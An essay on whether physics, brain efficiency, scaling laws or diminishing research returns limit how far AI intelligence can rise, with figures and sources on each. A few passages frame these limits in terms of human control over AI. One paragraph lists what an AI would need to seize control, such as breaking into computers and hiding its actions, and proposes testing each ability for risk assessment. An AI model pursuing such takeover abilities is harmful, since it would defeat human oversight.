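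Energy also limits speed. Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed in the 1960s that no computer could process more than about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, instead uses a later theorem, that a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly different state (*ħ* is the reduced Planck constant). A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second. If one kilogram of matter put all its energy, *mc*², into computing, the limit would be

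2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Dividing the work among more processors does not raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Nobody expects to build this machine. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if nearly every atom stored a bit. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2023, performed 1.7 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second.

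The limit on memory is the *Bekenstein bound*. A sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2) bits.

For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the same kilogram, based on the heat it could contain, is much lower, at about 2 × 10³¹ bits. He gives the memory of a laptop at the time as 10¹⁰ bits.

Finally, no signal can travel faster than light. Light crosses ten centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, while a fast nerve signal, at about 100 metres a second, takes a millisecond. Distance limits an AI more if it is spread around the world. A signal to the other side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds along the surface, so distant copies could not work together as closely as processors in one building.

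### How close the brain comes to Landauer's limit

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At room temperature, that much power allows at most

20 / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second.

At body temperature the figure is about 3% lower. Any estimate of how close the brain comes to this limit depends on assumptions about how many operations it performs and how many bits each operation erases.

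After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He thought 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ a plausible range. To get this range, he assumed that what matters is the electrical pulses reaching synapses, the connections between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives a pulse every one to ten seconds, and modelling the effect of a pulse takes 1 to 100 operations. Carlsmith was estimating an amount that would be enough, not the minimum, since a system designed differently from the brain might do the same things with fewer operations.

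Other estimates rest on very different assumptions:

| Source | Assumption | Bits erased per second | Brain's power compared with Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations, 128 bits erased in each | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.26 times, counting only the 3 watts used for computing and communication |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ operations, with 100 bits erased in each as an added assumption | 10¹⁷ | 70,000 times |
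| Sandberg | 10¹¹ pulses, one bit lost in each | 10¹¹ | 70 billion times |

*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* concludes that evolution has brought the brain almost to the limit of energy efficiency. The calculation behind this, in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), treats each operation as arithmetic on numbers with about 16 digits and assumes that the brain erases every bit of them. Brain cells are noisy, so their precision is probably much lower. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would use about 160 times the minimum energy instead of the calculated 1.26 times.

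The lowest estimate comes from *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016). It is based on a simple mathematical model of brain cells that loses about one bit per pulse, and Sandberg calls the resulting bound very weak. The estimates of how much the brain erases in the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about eight billion, so neither is a sound basis on its own for a claim about the limits of intelligence.

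Measurements in insects suggest that nerve cells use far more energy than the physical minimum. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, blowflies use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, some 17 million times Landauer's minimum. This energy use varies between types of cell and parts of the brain, so the figure for a human brain may be quite different.

Even if the human brain were at the limit, we could infer little about AI from it, because AI doesn't have to run on 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. AI may also need less computing for the same task. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, because people do it with slow, general-purpose thought, while a computer takes microseconds.

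Sandberg was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued in 2015 that a digital computer as capable as a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power consumption. Krauss assumed that the computer would need far more operations than most estimates of the brain suggest and would use the hardware of the time. A server running the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 draws about a billionth of Krauss's figure. The model does many tasks that people once thought required a human mind, though it can't do everything a person can.

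*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues more carefully that a superintelligence would need more energy than civilisation can supply. It limits this conclusion to the foreseeable future and accepts that superintelligence is possible in principle. Its argument therefore depends on the efficiency of engineering, which can change, rather than on a fixed limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls Landauer-scale limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

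### Google DeepMind's list of limits

Genewein and colleagues use "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a very demanding standard. An ASI must reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They stress that even such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of limit. Each leaves a good deal open:

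| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals faster than light, unlimited computing in a finite space | Far more computing than any present machine performs |
| Real time | Skipping an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately | Running many experiments at once |
| Physical manipulation | Building instantly, or arranging matter in every imaginable way | Building much faster than people do |
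| Ignorance and imprecise measurement | Perfect prediction and control, as with chaotic weather | Watching events and correcting course |
| Complexity theory | Quick exact answers to every hard problem | Good approximate answers to most cases |
| Logic | A general method for answering every mathematical question | Answers to particular questions |

All six limits also apply to people. They would protect human control only if people were already close to those limits on the tasks that matter, and the list does not show that people are.

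Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from the limits whether an ASI could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. A cure for ageing does not obviously violate any law of physics, but that is not evidence that anyone could find one.

In a few cases the limits do give an answer. Suppose an AI tries to guess a 256-bit encryption key by going through all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, and erases one bit for each guess. At room temperature this takes at least

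2²⁵⁶ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules,

which is more than a trillion times all the energy the Sun will emit in its lifetime. Intelligence cannot make that search affordable on a conventional computer. But the calculation does not rule out finding a flaw in the encryption or persuading someone to hand over the key, and an intelligent attacker would try those first.

Genewein and colleagues also think that AI will probably not level off around the human level, at least if one counts what groups of AI systems can do together. They think so mainly because digital systems have advantages that brains lack. With more computing power, a digital system can think faster and remember more. People can copy a trained system with everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience directly.

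These advantages make a strong case that a machine that matched a person would soon surpass people. Even if it were only 100 times faster, it would do a century's thinking in a year. The case is weaker for any particular task, because a thousand copies that share a blind spot may all fail where one does. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of near-identical models become much more intelligent by working together.

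### Arle's asymptote

Arle argues that intelligence has an asymptote, a level it can approach but never pass. This is close to true by definition on the Legg–Hutter measure, since a score that keeps rising but cannot exceed 1 must eventually level off. Arle's thesis contradicts Genewein and colleagues only if the asymptote is near the human level, which is an empirical claim.

There is good evidence for diminishing returns in brains made of nerve cells. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that brains cannot easily improve by growing, because signals then have further to travel. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Fibres also cannot usefully shrink much further to pack more cells together. Below about 150 to 200 nanometres across, random movements of single molecules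 set off so many false signals that a fibre becomes useless, and the thinnest fibres in the brain are already close to that size.

The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who helped calculate that limit, expects diminishing returns rather than a hard stop. His calculation applies to the parts evolution had to work with. Computer chips also become unreliable as their components shrink, but engineers can switch to a different technology, add more chips or use more power. The evidence therefore supports an asymptote near the human level for biological brains, but gives little reason to expect machines to level off there.

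Levelling off can also be misleading when later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the project about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. On a graph of success per step, the improvement from 99% to 99.99% would look like a plateau.

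### Is intelligence one quantity?

Another objection is that "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning, because intelligence is not one quantity that a machine could have more of. Psychologists have long disagreed about this. Louis Thurstone distinguished seven primary mental abilities, and J. P. Guilford's theory divided intelligence into 120 categories. Charles Spearman pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Many psychologists now combine the two views, with *g* at the top of a hierarchy and more specialised abilities below it.

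The correlation behind *g* comes from tests on people and need not hold for machines, as Deep Blue shows. Genewein and colleagues expect AI abilities to stay "jagged", far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

The Legg–Hutter measure reduces intelligence to a single number by averaging results, but any set of results can be averaged. Two students with the same average mark may be good at entirely different subjects. The number also does not show how people and machines compare on the tasks that human control depends on, which is the comparison that matters most for control.

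In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, accept the objection's premise that intelligence is not a single quantity. They also agree that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they reply that there is a clear gap between people and chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

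The reply refutes the claim that large overall advantages are impossible because ability has many sides. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and may be better at some tasks, yet they don't control their own habitat. But the gap between chimpanzees and humans does not show that something could be as far above humans. Much of the human advantage also comes from knowledge that people have built up over thousands of years, and a human alone in a forest without that knowledge would not dominate chimpanzees. AI systems already have access to much of it, so they would have to gain their advantage some other way, such as by using the knowledge faster or adding to it.

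If an AI's abilities are uneven, its weakest relevant skill may matter as much as its strongest. A system that could break into almost any computer might still fail to keep control of anything if it planned badly over long periods or could not hide its actions. Researchers would therefore learn more about the danger by testing each ability needed to take control than by estimating a system's general intelligence.

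## Language-model training and diminishing returns

AI progress could stall long before reaching any limit set by physics. Developers might run out of data or money, or AI research might show *diminishing returns*, where each further unit of effort or computing power yields a smaller improvement than the last. Language models are a good place to look for diminishing returns because developers have tracked one measure of their training for years.

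### Scoring a model's predictions

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Researchers note the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If the probabilities for three tokens were 50%, 25% and 80%, the loss is

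−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.77.

This average is also called log-perplexity. A model that always assigned a probability of 1 to what came next would have a loss of 0, but no model can achieve that on ordinary text, because a sentence beginning "I really like", for example, can continue in many ways.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula, or *scaling law*, to their losses:

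L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937.

Doubling the model to 140 billion parameters takes about twice as much computing power and reduces the loss to 1.919. Doubling it again adds about twice as much computing power as the first doubling did, but reduces the loss by less, to 1.905. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text would have a loss of 1.853.

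With unlimited text as well, the loss would fall to the floor, E, which represents the unpredictability of the text itself, such as whether an author wrote "big" or "large". Nobody has observed E directly. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they estimated it at 1.82 instead of 1.69.

The floor limits how well anything can predict that text, which is different from a limit on ability. In an example Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2023, a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reliably predicts the primes has to factor the product, which is much harder. Predicting human text perfectly could therefore take far more than human ability.

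Small changes in loss can also accompany large changes in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether a proof is correct, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The model's average loss falls by only (ln 90)/1,000, or 0.0045, about a quarter of the improvement from the first doubling above.

### OpenAI's loss falls seven times faster

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining and before any further training. He proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Companies could agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

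Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

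The 2022 formula would have suggested a slowdown. If developers multiply model size and training text by the same factors every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a roughly constant percentage, so the loss falls by less each year.

One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research, and another is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. The fitted lines are compatible with catching up, because the fall averages only 0.04 to 0.05 a year over the whole period from 2022 to late 2026.

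Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives the catching-up explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

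The measurement may also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges testing the models on a small amount of data. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects a per-token average unless someone corrects for it. Because the test consists of code, a company could also reduce the loss by adding code to the training text, without making the model better at predicting anything else.

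Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help separate better methods from larger training runs. The next few models will also help. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fast decline should end when the backlog does, but if AI is speeding up the research, the decline should continue.

### Flat loss and rising ability

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4, in 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though their loss stayed almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

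Most of that improvement came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Pretraining loss does not measure this stage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

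The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but two broad capability indexes showed no break then. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested a possible reason, which is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. OpenAI's models may have gained from lower loss and from longer output in different proportions at different times.

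Epoch AI found that scores on three of its four capability measures rose faster once reasoning models arrived. Scores on the fourth, which allowed a model only five attempts at writing working code without outside tools, kept rising at the old pace. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the pace of progress about doubled once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, the later speed-up may be the same improvement in training reaching a second company, and it is not evidence that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

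### Chollet, Bloom and Thorstad on why progress might slow

I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued against this in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In outline:

1. Intelligence is always specialised for certain problems. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long.
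2. A person's surroundings limit what their intelligence can achieve. Most people with very high IQs do not make great discoveries.
3. People owe most of their abilities to tools and knowledge that civilisation has built up. No individual brain has designed anything more intelligent than itself.
4. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet it has progressed at a roughly steady pace even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially.
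5. An AI that worked on improving AI would therefore also progress steadily, without an explosion.

Chollet supports the first step with a theorem that no method does better than another when averaged over all possible problems. No observation could refute the theorem, but it gives problems with no pattern as much weight as the ones people face. The third step is weaker against AI than against a lone human genius, because thousands of AI agents can divide up research much as scientists do. The fourth step, which is empirical, is the most important.

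The best evidence for it comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades. By the 2010s, however, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his co-authors found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

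Chip density still kept doubling because companies hired more researchers, so the finding implies a slowdown only if research effort stops growing fast enough. AI systems that do research add to that effort, and developers can increase their number much faster than universities can train human researchers.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses these results to argue against the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. Besides citing rising difficulty, he argues that a single slow step can hold back a whole process and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. He also cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in which steady improvements in performance required exponentially more computing power.

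Whether such returns are small depends partly on the scale used to measure them. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply the stronger side's odds by ten, so steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad's argument remains strong against the claim that explosive growth is the likely default, but even without explosive growth, AI would far exceed people if it kept improving at its present speed for long enough.

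### When research speeds itself up

Better AI makes AI research faster, but it also uses up the easier ideas, so the next improvement is harder. A simple model shows what happens when one effect outpaces the other.

Suppose AI's efficiency takes 12 months to double, and that each doubling also doubles the speed of research. Suppose also that each doubling makes the next one harder by a factor *h*. After *n* doublings, the next one takes

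12 × (*h*/2)^*n* months.

In the last row of the table, AI speeds up only 90% of the work. The other 10% takes as long as before, for example because people have to wait for a factory or approve a decision.

| Case | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1.5 | 9 months | 3.8 months | 0.9 months | 3.8 years |
| *h* = 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
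| *h* = 3 | 18 months | 61 months | 461 months | 113 years |
| *h* = 1.5, with 10% of the work unaided | 9.9 months | 9.5 months | 47 months | 15 years |

In the first row, research outpaces the rising difficulty, and the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds four years. That would mean infinite progress in a finite time, so the model must fail at some point. Genewein and colleagues observe that obstacles in real systems usually slow such growth well before it becomes infinite and turn it into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when that will happen to AI research.

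The model has no ceiling in any row, so efficiency always doubles again eventually. But in the third row the tenth doubling takes 38 years, which would look like a plateau to anyone living through it.

In the last row, progress speeds up until the fourth doubling, which takes 8.6 months, and then slows because of the unaided work. A few years of acceleration therefore don't show that an explosion has begun.

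The real values are uncertain. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was clearly helping researchers get more done, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

Past progress may also make *h* look too low. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that some new training methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient, but makes runs that are 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If training runs grew while researchers were measuring progress, some of the apparent progress in methods came from the extra computing power. AI researchers working with a fixed amount of hardware could not count on that help. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because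 companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish the data needed to settle the question.

### Choosing experiments and proving theorems

AI may be able to speed up even the work of deciding which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every trial, ran them. Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much from its computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

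This is direct evidence that the skill TasteVal measures did not plateau in 2026. It also shows that the best of those experts were below the ceiling on these tasks. It doesn't show how far below, because nobody knows the minimum computing power needed. Choosing experiments faster also doesn't remove the other delays in research, such as building data centres or waiting for a long training run to finish.

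The change in mathematics has been even more sudden. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. djbinder found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that none exist. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

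Mathematics in 2026 does not fit Chollet's view that science advances at a steady pace. The finding by Bloom and his co-authors can still hold, though, because developers have added a vast amount of AI effort, and progress can speed up even while each unit of effort achieves less. To find out whether each unit is achieving less, researchers would need to know how much computing power each solution took and how that changed as the easier problems ran out.

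The count is also limited by the number of problems left. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would last just over a year, after which the count must fall to zero even if AI keeps improving. Other measures are already so close to their maximum that later models can hardly improve on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

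A few mathematical problems have a known limit on how far results can improve. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped reduce it to 186. No one can prove a figure below 2, since all primes except 2 are odd. That limit is not evidence of how good AI can become at the rest of mathematics, or at anything else.

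Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check a proof quickly. A new drug or chip factory takes much longer to test, so a similar burst of progress may not follow there.

### Running out of data, money or methods

Genewein and colleagues discuss several obstacles that could slow or stop progress beyond the human level, and ways round some of them:

| Obstacle | Possible way round it |
|---|---|
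| High-quality training text runs out | Models learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world |
| Spending on hardware cannot keep growing | Chips and training methods continue to improve |
| Each new ability takes exponentially more computing power | AI systems speed up AI research |
| The most capable models need much more computing power to run | The cost of running a model of a given ability keeps falling |
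| Present methods reach their natural limits, perhaps by the end of the decade | Researchers find a different approach to AI |

They estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of training methods by 3. *Effective compute*, a measure of computing power that includes better methods, therefore grows each year by the product of these factors, about 11, which they round down to 10.

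If spending stopped growing but chips and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. By the 2022 formula, with growth divided evenly between model size and training text, this would reduce the loss above the floor by about 20% a year, compared with about 30% for tenfold growth. Progress would therefore slow but not stop. However, it is a large assumption that chips and methods would keep improving at this rate, because much of the research on both also depends on investment.

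Data may be the more serious obstacle. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If developers run short of ways to improve their data, they lose the larger source of past gains. But the training runs were very small, so the test would understate the value of designs that help most in large runs.

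None of these obstacles shows a ceiling near the human level, since a shortage of text or money would cause only a plateau. OpenAI's language-model loss, for example, was nearly flat for almost three years and then started falling again.

Rapid progress cannot show that the ceiling is high, either. Suppose three abilities each start at 1 and nearly double every year at first, following S-shaped curves that level off at 100, 1,000 and 10,000. After three years they are at 7.5, 7.9 and 8.0. Measurement error could easily hide these differences, even though the third ability will eventually reach 100 times the level of the first.
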